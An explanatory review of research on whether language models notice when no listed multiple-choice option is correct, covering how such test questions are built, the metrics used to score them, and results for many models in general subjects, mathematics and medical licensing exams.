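# Can language models recognize questions that have no correct listed answer?

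## What does it mean for a question to have no correct listed answer?

Researchers often use multiple-choice exams to measure the knowledge of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because a computer can mark the answers. The questions come from medical licensing tests, law and school science. Nearly all of these exams come with an unstated guarantee that one of the listed options is right. A model can therefore score well by picking the option that fits best, without checking whether it is true.

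Outside an exam, the listed options are not guaranteed to include the correct answer. A list of candidate diagnoses may leave out the disease the patient has. Similarly, when a lawyer checks a citation, the right authority is often missing from the candidates, as Demir argues in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), and a useful system should then report that it is missing instead of choosing the closest case. A growing number of experiments deliberately remove the guarantee of a correct option and record what models do.

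### One case in four forms

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests of 23 models with a small appendicitis case. Here is a slightly simpler version, altered in three ways.

1. The original: a patient has abdominal pain, and a CT scan shows a dilated, inflamed appendix. Is the most likely diagnosis appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall)?
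2. The right option replaced: same patient and same scan, but "none of the above" stands where appendicitis stood.
3. The decisive finding deleted: the patient has abdominal pain. All four diagnoses are back on the list, but the scan is gone.
4. The organ invented: the scan shows a dilated, inflamed Glianorex, and the list offers the original four diagnoses. The Glianorex does not exist. Griot (2025) made it up for a fictional medical benchmark, to separate reasoning from memorized knowledge.

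A good response to the original question is "appendicitis". A good response to the second form is "none of the above", and a model free to write text would ideally add that the patient has appendicitis. A good response to the third is to decline to pick an option and ask what imaging showed. A good response to the fourth is to point out that the Glianorex does not exist. Choosing "none of the above" there would be defensible, since no listed diagnosis follows from the finding, but the user would still think the organ is real.

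The second form is a no-correct-option question, in which none of the substantive options is right. It is still answerable, because the added choice, the none option, is true. The third form is a missing-information question. Both the third and fourth forms belong to the broader class of unanswerable questions, which no one could answer as posed.

### Three judgements that are easy to confuse

Answering "none of these is right" requires rejecting every listed option, which a person can do without knowing the right answer. For example, if the listed diagnoses all involve the gallbladder, the pancreas or the bowel wall, someone who can see that the scan shows no trouble in any of them can choose the none option without ever having heard of appendicitis, the right diagnosis.

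"Nobody could tell from this" means that the evidence is insufficient to choose an answer. That response fits the third form, where "none of these is right" would be a mistake. The patient may well have appendicitis, in which case one of the options is correct, but the evidence doesn't show which.

"I do not know" is a report about whoever is answering. A first-year student could honestly give it on the original question, which has nothing wrong with it. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) draws this line for questions about a supplied text: either the model cannot make proper use of the text, or the text itself is insufficient. (It is close to the line that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, draw between questions about the world and questions about the model.)

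Test designers do not always keep the three apart. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a medical test with a single option reading "I don't know or cannot answer". Picking it could indicate either that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question can't be answered. There is some evidence that the distinctions matter in practice. In a reanalysis of that test, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), the smaller of two models recognized unanswerable questions more often than missing answers, while the larger one did the reverse. Two models are a small sample, but this pattern would be odd if both skills depended on a single general ability to detect that something is wrong.

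Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish three reasons a question can be unanswerable: the question omits needed information (a math problem lacks a quantity), the accompanying text omits it, or no one knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" They want models to behave the same way in all three cases, but caution that a model need not represent the three in the same way internally. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use finer categories, adding questions with false premises (the Glianorex case), questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training, and questions that depend on personal viewpoint.

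Deleting information does not always make a question unanswerable, so each deletion has to be checked. In Du and colleagues' original case, the pain is in the lower right abdomen. If only the scan were deleted, a doctor would still think of appendicitis first, so the version above also leaves out where the pain is. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) examines the same problem in 53 puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, in which solvers translate phrases of an unfamiliar language using a few worked examples. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, two questions need the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example. For every example in every puzzle, Majmudar and Filatova counted the questions that would lose a word they needed if that example were deleted. In 46 puzzles, at least one deletion removed a needed word. In the other seven, the examples overlapped so much that no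 single deletion did.

Their method pairs each damaged puzzle with an intact version that differs by one example, so that difference is the likely cause of any change in a model's behavior. They acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that it counts only whole words, while a clever solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from parts that survive elsewhere. A test's author can therefore sometimes be wrong to label a question unanswerable.

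### Abstention and where the tests came from

Abstention means declining to commit to a substantive answer. On a multiple-choice test, a model abstains by choosing a none option or a "don't know" option. In free text, where there are many more ways to abstain, Kirichenko and colleagues count admissions of ignorance, expressions of uncertainty, and replies that point out what makes the question unanswerable. In their example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Asking for the weight counts as abstention, and it is plainly the most helpful reply. Because the definition is so broad, someone has to judge which replies fit it. They used another language model as the judge, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Multiple-choice tests avoid this source of error, but they also show the model in advance that abstaining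 is allowed.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, an influential early test of this kind. The original SQuAD asked systems to find answers in short encyclopedia passages, and every question had one. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the passages, so systems also had to learn when not to answer. Paid workers wrote these questions to look like the answerable ones, and each passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling just before the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The best system scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people. The same design had scored 85.8 on the original test.

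In SQuAD 2.0, the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a distractor, a wrong answer that looks plausible. In multiple-choice tests, the distractors are the wrong options, and their quality largely determines how hard it is to notice that the right one is missing. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, about half of their answers matched the distractor exactly, and the same was true of people. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 supposedly unanswerable questions by hand and found that seven had an answer.

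### Probabilities, and models that return nothing else

Some newer systems, called decision models, take a passage and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026 as a "System One" model, a name that alludes to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Developers build decision models on top of language models, so the two differ mainly in their training and the form of their output.

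Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho point out in *Jev in Medicine* (2026) that Jev can return only listed options, so it has to choose one even when all of them are wrong. It can abstain openly only if the user has supplied an option for that. Without "none of the above" in the second form of the appendicitis case, Jev would have to name a disease the patient does not have, whereas a chatbot could object in writing.

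A decision model gives probabilities that a user can act on if they are good. They can be good in two separate ways. One is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a model assigns 80% should be right. Researchers often summarize calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by stated probability and averaging the gaps between probability and accuracy across the bins (the "expected calibration error").

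AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives the none option probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 on two questions with no correct option, and 0.4 and 0.1 on two questions that have a correct option. Pairing each question of the first kind with each of the second gives four pairs. The question with no correct option has the higher probability in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

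A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same probability. Halving every "none" probability would not change the AUROC but could make the calibration much worse.

The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which two kinds of case it separates. Demir uses the probability of the none option to separate questions without a correct option from questions with one, which directly measures whether a model can tell that the right answer is missing. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho use the probability of the chosen answer to separate right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't measure this directly.

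With a usable ranking, the user can set a threshold and have the system abstain whenever the probability of "none" exceeds it, as the SQuAD 2.0 systems did in 2018. A lower threshold catches more questions with no correct listed answer but also rejects more correct answers. The user can't make this adjustment if the model returns only its chosen option.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Three rates describe a model's behavior on a test that mixes questions that have a correct option with questions that don't. Missing-answer recall is the share of questions without a correct option on which the model chooses the none option. The wrong-pick rate is the share of those questions on which it chooses a substantive option. The false-abstention rate is the share of questions with a correct option on which it abstains.

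If the none option is the only way to abstain, the first two rates sum to one, so either gives the other. If the list also has a "don't know" option, the rates may sum to less than one, because a model can choose "don't know" instead of the none option or a wrong answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho therefore report a separate "unknown recall" for the questions on which "I don't know or cannot answer" is the correct choice.

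Suppose two models take a test of 200 questions. Every question includes a none option, and for 60 of them, none of the other options is correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No correct option (60): chooses "none" | 12 | 42 |
| No correct option (60): chooses a wrong option | 48 | 18 |
| Correct option present (140): chooses it | 132 | 102 |
| Correct option present (140): chooses a wrong option | 8 | 10 |
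| Correct option present (140): chooses "none" | 0 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Missing-answer recall | 20% | 70% |
| Wrong-pick rate | 80% | 30% |
| False-abstention rate | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong answers it commits to | 56 | 28 |

Both models get 144 questions right, but A gives 56 wrong answers, while B gives 28 and needlessly abstains on another 28.

Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For legal research, Demir scores systems by multiplying the number of wrong citations by a factor *k* and adding the number of needless reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is. Model A scores 56*k* and model B scores 28*k* + 28, and lower is better. At *k* = 1 they tie at 56, as they do on accuracy. At *k* = 5, A scores 280 and B scores 168. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, but a false citation in a court filing very likely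 does more harm than an extra lookup.

The tie also depends on the share of questions that lack a correct option, which is 30% here. If the share were 10% and each model behaved the same way, A would score about 87% and B about 73%. At 50%, A would score 57% and B 71%. Whoever assembles the test therefore determines which model scores higher by choosing that share, perhaps without meaning to.

Measuring whether a model recognizes that no listed answer is right requires at least both missing-answer recall and the false-abstention rate. Accuracy alone is not enough, and neither is missing-answer recall, since a model that always chose "none" would have perfect recall and be useless. SQuAD 2.0's headline score had the same weakness, because a system that abstained on every question would have earned 48.9 points, not far below the best real system's 66.3.

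## How are such questions made, and how do models do on them across subjects?

Researchers usually make no-correct-option questions by editing an existing exam, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from college mathematics to international law. Editing takes less work than writing new questions, and it lets researchers compare a model's answers to the same question before and after the change. But questions are easy to edit badly, and flawed questions probably explain some of the failures in the published results.

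### Building the questions

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit rules for the procedure. One example question asks for the chemical symbol for gold and lists Au, Ag, Fe and Cu as options.

1. Pick questions with one definite answer. This one qualifies, because no other symbol is approximately right.
2. Replace the right option. "None of the above" now stands where Au stood, and it is the correct choice.
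3. Make a control version in which "none of the above" replaces a random distractor, say Fe. Au is still on the list and still correct.
4. Check that step 2 really left no correct option.

Without the control, a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. A model might do worse because of the odd phrase in the list, but then its accuracy should fall on both versions. If it does much worse only when "none" is right, the difficulty lies in rejecting all the other options.

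Most bad questions get in at step 1. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the correct answer is listed as a fetus. If that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a plausible choice, because it names the stage just before and the boundary between the two is partly a matter of convention. Automatic scoring would count "an embryo" as a failure to notice the missing answer, but a biology teacher might accept it as the best remaining option. Tam and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose options form a sequence. They would also reject a question about which size of cannula to use, because without the right size, the next one up or down is the natural choice.

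Estimates of how much of MMLU has this problem vary widely. Tam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply their rules, and it classified 73% of questions as suitable in the average science or engineering subject but only 50% in the average social science. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, estimated that about 20% of questions were unsuitable. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, dropped 34 of their 400 MMLU questions because another option might be right, and another 26 because the answer key was doubtful.

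All three groups used language models for a first pass and checked some of the output themselves. Review by experts in each subject would be more convincing. Tam and colleagues report that GPT-4o and human checkers agreed on 72.4% of a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. At least one of those figures must be wrong, since kappa corrects for chance agreement and so can't exceed the raw agreement rate.

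Kim and Jung screened 1,237 mathematics questions and removed 119 because the key was wrong or a distractor was equivalent to the labeled answer. In one removed question, a zoo has 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The labeled answer for their ratio is 1:4, but one of the distractors is the equivalent ratio 15:60. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 17.5% of the questions before the screening and 11.6% after it, so about 40% of its apparent failures came from the 10% of questions they removed.

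Some of the best-known results come from tests with much lighter screening. Kadavath and colleagues altered every MMLU question and acknowledged that some might become ambiguous. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used a script to remove questions with options such as "all of the above", but that script wouldn't catch the embryo question. Both sets of results probably overstate how often models fail.

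### The best-answer convention

Many exams, including the US medical licensing exam, ask for the single best answer. Students learn to pick the closest option even if they would have worded it differently. Elhady and colleagues therefore distinguish "single correct answer" questions, where every distractor is false, from "single best answer" questions, where some distractors are partly right. For example, one MMLU question asks which definition best describes media convergence. The best option is the merging of media into one digital format, and the second best is the conglomeration of media companies. Without the best option, someone used to picking the closest answer would choose the conglomeration, and it would be unfair to mark only "none of the above" as correct. Elhady and colleagues leave such questions unaltered.

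Following the convention is usually sensible. A student who calculates 1.58 and finds 1.6 but not 1.58 on the list should assume that the examiner rounded. Language models are trained on many exams, so they may have learned to do the same.

Kim and Jung print two responses in which this seems to happen. In one, GPT-5 mini had to sum an infinite series and correctly got about 1.582. When 1.581 was on the list, the model chose it. When it was missing, the model did the same calculation and then picked 1.618 as "the closest choice". In the other, on a problem about graphs, the model worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not an option. It then concluded that the examiner must have meant a better-known problem whose answer is 6.

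Both sets of instructions said to abstain if no choice was correct, so being told to abstain did not always override the habit. Two hand-picked examples don't show how common the habit is, but *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes it as a general account of how models take these tests.

### Models before 2026

In an early version of the test, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so "none" was right only when the option it replaced had been right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, even in their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That model was strongly biased against choosing "none", and showing it five or even 20 solved questions beforehand did not fix this. This is a little surprising,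 since the examples should at least have made clear that "none" was sometimes right.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 newer models on all three versions of their questions. The table gives the percentage correct for some of them.

| Model | Original | "None" is right | "None" is a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 60.3 | 80.8 |
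| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0 | 38.4 | 82.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

When "none" was right, 20 of the 28 models lost between 30 and 50 percentage points. The third column is missing-answer recall, so the average model correctly chose "none" on about a third of these questions. Six models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so they were probably avoiding the option, not just failing to work out the answer.

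In the control, models lost about 6 points on average, and their ranking barely changed. Although this loss is small, a model that ignored "none" should have scored slightly higher on the control than on the original, because it had one fewer real distractor to reject. Some models may therefore have chosen "none" when the right answer was on the list. Tam and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but for the three strongest models in the original test, the false-abstention rate can't have been above about 15%, their total error rate.

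The wording of the option also affects accuracy. Tam and colleagues tried four phrasings on three of the smaller models. Average accuracy was 37% with "none of the above" and 24% with "answer not found". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on five-option school mathematics problems in which the last option was always right. The model scored 32% when that option read "none of the above" and 17% when it read "something else". With eleven options, both scores were around 12%. Models seem to do best with phrases they would have seen in real exams, but no wording in either experiment brought accuracy near the normal level.

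Sánchez Salido and colleagues used the phrase "none of the other answers" on MMLU and on a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. Their 16 models lost 57% of their original accuracy on the English MMLU, on average, and 50% on the entrance exam. The spread was very wide:

- GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%.
- o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%.
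- A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72% to 60%.

The last two are reasoning models, which means that their developers trained them to write out long intermediate steps before answering.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues think the losses mostly reflect memorization. A model may have seen an MMLU question together with its answer in training, but it can't have memorized "none of the other answers" as the reply. The larger loss on MMLU, the public exam, is consistent with this, although the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. But if models were recalling text, they should also lose more on a question in its original language than on a translation, which they are less likely to have seen. The average loss was slightly larger for the translation in both exams (58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% for the entrance exam). These differences are tiny,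 but they are in the opposite direction from what recall would produce, so memorization is at best part of the explanation.

Elhady and colleagues replaced a random option with "none" instead of always replacing the right one, so "none" was correct only some of the time. The 18 open models they tested still lost 12 points on average across six exams.

### Calculating an answer and comparing options

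The losses depend heavily on the subject. In Tam and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, but by 61% in questions on human aging and 66% in business ethics. (Their abstract gives 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics. The two sets of figures would be consistent if the abstract used percentage points and the main text used shares of the original score, but the paper does not say so.)

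Tam and colleagues suggest that models solve the two kinds of question differently. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer, look for it on the list, and easily choose "none" if it isn't there. In business ethics, there is usually nothing to calculate, so the model compares the options and picks the best one, even if all of them are bad. To choose "none", it would also need some idea of how good an answer must be to count as correct.

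We can check this against the entrance exam, where Sánchez Salido and colleagues score each subject on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. These are results for two models on the English version.

| Subject | o3-mini, original | o3-mini, "none" is right | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, "none" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Biology | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
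| Economics | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Psychology | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Spanish language | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Literature | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

o3-mini lost nothing in mathematics and nearly everything in literature, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o did lose some ground in mathematics, but the prompt told it to reply with only a letter, so it had no room to calculate.

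The biology scores fit this theory less closely, because both models still scored well in a subject that involves little calculation. It may be more accurate to say that a model recognizes a missing answer when it can produce the exact answer without the list, either by calculating it or by recalling a precise term.

Faulty questions may explain part of the gap between subjects. Questions in the humanities and social sciences are more likely to have a defensible second-best answer, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not screen for this, so some of the collapse in performance on literature may come from faulty questions. Tam and colleagues did screen for it and still found a large gap, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain all of it. But it is unclear how good their screening was, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is real.

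### When the only choices are A and B

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models no option to abstain. Each question had two wrong options, and the prompt told the model to respond with only A or B. For example, a question might ask for 0 + 0 and offer 1 and 4. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer itself. One version of the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed, another gave no hint, and a third told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong.

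On simple addition questions with two wrong options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both options 99% of the time when warned that neither might be correct, 0.1% of the time with no hint, and never when ordered to choose. GPT-4o rejected both about 1% of the time with the warning and never without it, although it got every question right when one of the two options was correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected both 97% of the time with the warning, 65% with no hint, and 57% when ordered to choose. Results were similarly poor on a sample of medical exam questions.

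A model that can add can surely tell that 0 + 0 is neither 1 nor 4. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model will break a formatting instruction to object, rather than whether it can tell that something is wrong. One sentence in the prompt took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 99% to almost zero, which is hard to explain any other way. In a follow-up with four models, Góral and colleagues removed the instruction to answer only A or B, and the models objected more often.

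When Góral and colleagues offered random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" as answers to arithmetic problems, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked one. Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, always refused. On the addition test with no hint, this base version passed 99% of the time, and the assistant version passed 16%. Assistant training can apparently make a model less likely to object, but it doesn't always do so, since the fully trained version of DeepSeekMath-7B passed every time.

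### How people do on the same kind of question

Human examinees also struggle with "none of the above", an option exam designers have argued about for decades. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none" was the right answer. Elhady and colleagues cite research suggesting that the option lowers examinees' confidence and leads them to avoid it even when it is correct. Tam and colleagues also draw a parallel with research on eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a police lineup even when they should identify no one.

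Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions in which every option was wrong. On average, people got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and caught 2.02 of the trick questions. Fourteen people caught none. An average of 2.02 means 101 catches in total, so at least 29 of the other 36 people must have caught all three. This contradicts Góral and colleagues' conclusion that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions. The people who caught all three and those who caught none seem to have differed less in ability than in what they thought the instructions allowed.

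People also find these questions harder than ordinary ones, so a fall in a model's accuracy is not by itself evidence that it lacks some kind of judgement that people have. The human results also suggest that such questions are legitimate test material. Tam and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson in which exam questions with a "none" option were about as reliable as questions without one. Their own results for models suggest the same. In all four groups of subjects, questions separated the strongest 27% of models from the weakest 27% more clearly when "none" was the right answer.

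The average model's score fell by 39 points, compared with about 20 for the students. These figures are only roughly comparable because no one has given both groups the same questions under the same conditions. The strongest models did better than average. DeepSeek-V3 lost 28% of its original score, less than the 32% the students lost of theirs.

But the students had started at 61%, so they presumably didn't know many of the answers and would have had trouble noticing when those answers were missing. DeepSeek-V3 had started at 91%, so it could answer most of the questions, yet it lost nearly the same share of its score as the students did.

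### Newer models

These results all come from models released by early 2025, which are now far behind the best. Kim and Jung's October 2026 test included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, though not the strongest models of late 2026. It used ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the correct option removed. The prompt told models to answer "ABSTAIN" if no option was correct. It also told them they would score 4 points for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

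Kim and Jung also separated cases where a model didn't know the answer from cases where it knew the answer but failed to reject the wrong options. For each model, they computed the wrong-pick rate only on questions whose original version it had answered correctly three times out of three. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | Wrong-pick rate on reliably answered questions |
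|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

GPT-5 and its mini version did far better than the GPT-4.1 models. The last two columns are close together, which means that missing knowledge explains few of the remaining errors. In those cases, the newer models usually had the knowledge to answer correctly but picked something else. Most of them ran at a low reasoning setting, so these may not be their best results.

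Mathematics is also the subject where models have the least trouble. Kim and Jung gave GPT-5 mini the 340 questions from their mixed MMLU set that passed screening. It answered 94% of them correctly in their original form. When the correct option was removed, it picked a wrong one 46.5% of the time, and it still did so 42.2% of the time on questions it had answered reliably. This is the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who wants to use such models in medicine or law. However, the sample is fairly small, and the only other model tested on that version was the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which picked a wrong option 40.3% of the time.

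Explicitly telling the model to abstain if no choice was correct made a large difference, while raising the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points made almost none. Given only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably answered, compared with 9.1% when it had the explicit instruction.

Part of that gap may reflect reasonable guessing. If *p* is the chance that the best remaining option is right, guessing earns 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.2. A model that was 75% sure that nothing on the list was right should therefore still guess. A higher penalty raises the threshold (to one third when a wrong answer loses two points), so a model weighing the odds should have abstained more often as the penalty rose, but this didn't happen, at least when the explicit instruction was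 also present.

Kim and Jung's test has no false-abstention rate because models had no option to abstain on the original questions. The low wrong-pick rates in mathematics are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that the models can distinguish questions that have a correct listed answer from those that don't.

A model can also correctly choose "none" with poor reasoning. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions with missing information, where "none of the above" had replaced the original answer. Most models still tried to answer. Many of those that chose "none" gave explanations that didn't support the choice, and eight models had a consistent gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy. Such models may choose "none" just because a question is hard.

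How often decision models, which return only probabilities, recognize that no listed answer is correct depends heavily on the distractors. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several of these models on lists that had no correct choice, plus a "none" option. The models chose "none" 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices were random. They chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with each question's own distractors, but only 7% to 37% of the time on lists built from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Almost any model can reject options unrelated to the question, but the wrong options in expert subjects tend to resemble the right one.

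## What happens in medicine when the right answer is removed from the list?

Medical licensing questions suit this test because the best models now answer nearly all of them correctly when the right option is listed. The usual source is MedQA, a public collection drawn from the US licensing exam. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave its 1,273 test questions to 28 model configurations in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, and the best one scored 96.9%. If a model that strong fails to notice that the right option has been removed, missing knowledge is rarely the reason.

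### Sixty-eight licensing questions

The best-known test of this kind is older and used weaker models. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance" in their printed example) with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models answered the original and modified versions of these 68, prompted to reason step by step.

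| Model | Correct, original | Correct, "none" is right | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| (see below) | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 |
| (see below) | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 |
| (see below) | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

The three unnamed rows are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but the paper's text gives these models different drops than its table does. The paper also calls the drops "relative", although they are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 10% of its score and Llama 47%.

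The confidence intervals are also a problem, because Bedi and colleagues probably calculated them on a different set of 74 questions. With 68 questions, accuracy can only change in steps of 1/68, but neither endpoint of DeepSeek-R1's interval (2.70 to 18.92 points) is a multiple of that. Both are multiples of 1/74, as are the endpoints of the other five intervals.

This hardly matters for the larger drops, which are far too big to be chance, but it matters more for DeepSeek-R1, whose net drop was six questions. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, gives *p* = 0.03 if the model lost six and gained none, but *p* = 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one. The claim that even the best model declined significantly may therefore depend on a single question.

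### Does a drop show pattern matching?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning doesn't change. They take the drops in score as a sign that models rely on pattern matching instead.

But the reasoning does change, because the model has to reject all three remaining options instead of finding the best of four. People find this harder too. The students in DiBattista's experiment lost about a third of their score when "none" was right, which doesn't mean they weren't reasoning. Bedi and colleagues did not give their questions to doctors, so we don't know how large a drop to expect from someone who does reason. They also did not test a version in which "none" replaced a wrong option, so some of the drop could come from a tendency to avoid choosing "none".

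The clinician's check removed 32 of the 100 questions, presumably often because another option became defensible once the best one was gone. In the remaining 68, the options left should be clearly wrong, and a model that understood the case should have found them fairly easy to reject. Failures on these questions are therefore stronger evidence against the models than failures on an unscreened set. However, the screening relied on one clinician's judgement, and the reported drops include questions that the models had answered wrongly in the first place.

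"Pattern matching" could mean either that a model recalls the answer to a question it saw in training or that it compares the options and picks the one that looks best. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) provides some evidence on both.

In a test of recall, twelve models were given the first half of each of 180 medical exam questions and asked for the second half. Naming the source exam made no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals, and only 14 of 4,320 were nearly verbatim. This is weak evidence against recall, since a model could remember an answer without remembering the wording of the question.

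The same models answered 2,576 questions with and without the listed options, to test how much they depended on them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. This drop somewhat overstates the dependence, because some questions make little sense without a list (one asks for "the true statement" about a molar). Still, the average model apparently couldn't produce the answer to a large share of the questions for which it could pick the answer from a list. If noticing a missing answer depends on being able to produce it, as the results in mathematics suggest, we should expect large drops in medicine when the right answer is removed.

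So comparing options is the likelier explanation of the drops. Relying on comparison is a weakness, but comparing four diagnoses well takes a good deal of medical knowledge and is arguably a kind of reasoning. The results on the 68 questions show that these six models were bad at rejecting a whole list, but they show little about how the models reached their answers when the right answer was listed.

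### Twenty-three models in October 2026

Du and colleagues ran a much larger removal test, on 2,382 questions from four datasets:

- 1,000 excerpts from hospital records, each with four candidate diagnosis codes.
- 1,000 hospital cases of abdominal pain, always with the same four candidates (appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis).
- 252 questions from MedQA.
- 130 questions from MedXpertQA, a harder exam with ten options per question.

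Du and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and left the other options in place. The 23 configurations were two versions of Jev, ten similar decision models and eleven ordinary language models. None of them could write out any reasoning. For the language models, Du and colleagues supplied the opening words of the reply and recorded the probability of each option's label as the next word.

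Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. The table shows a selection, in percent. The last column shows missing-answer recall on only the questions the model had answered correctly before the change.

| Model | Original accuracy | "None" is right | "None" is right, originally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux-27B | 83.3 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| D3-27B | 82.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
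| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.9 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 72.1 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
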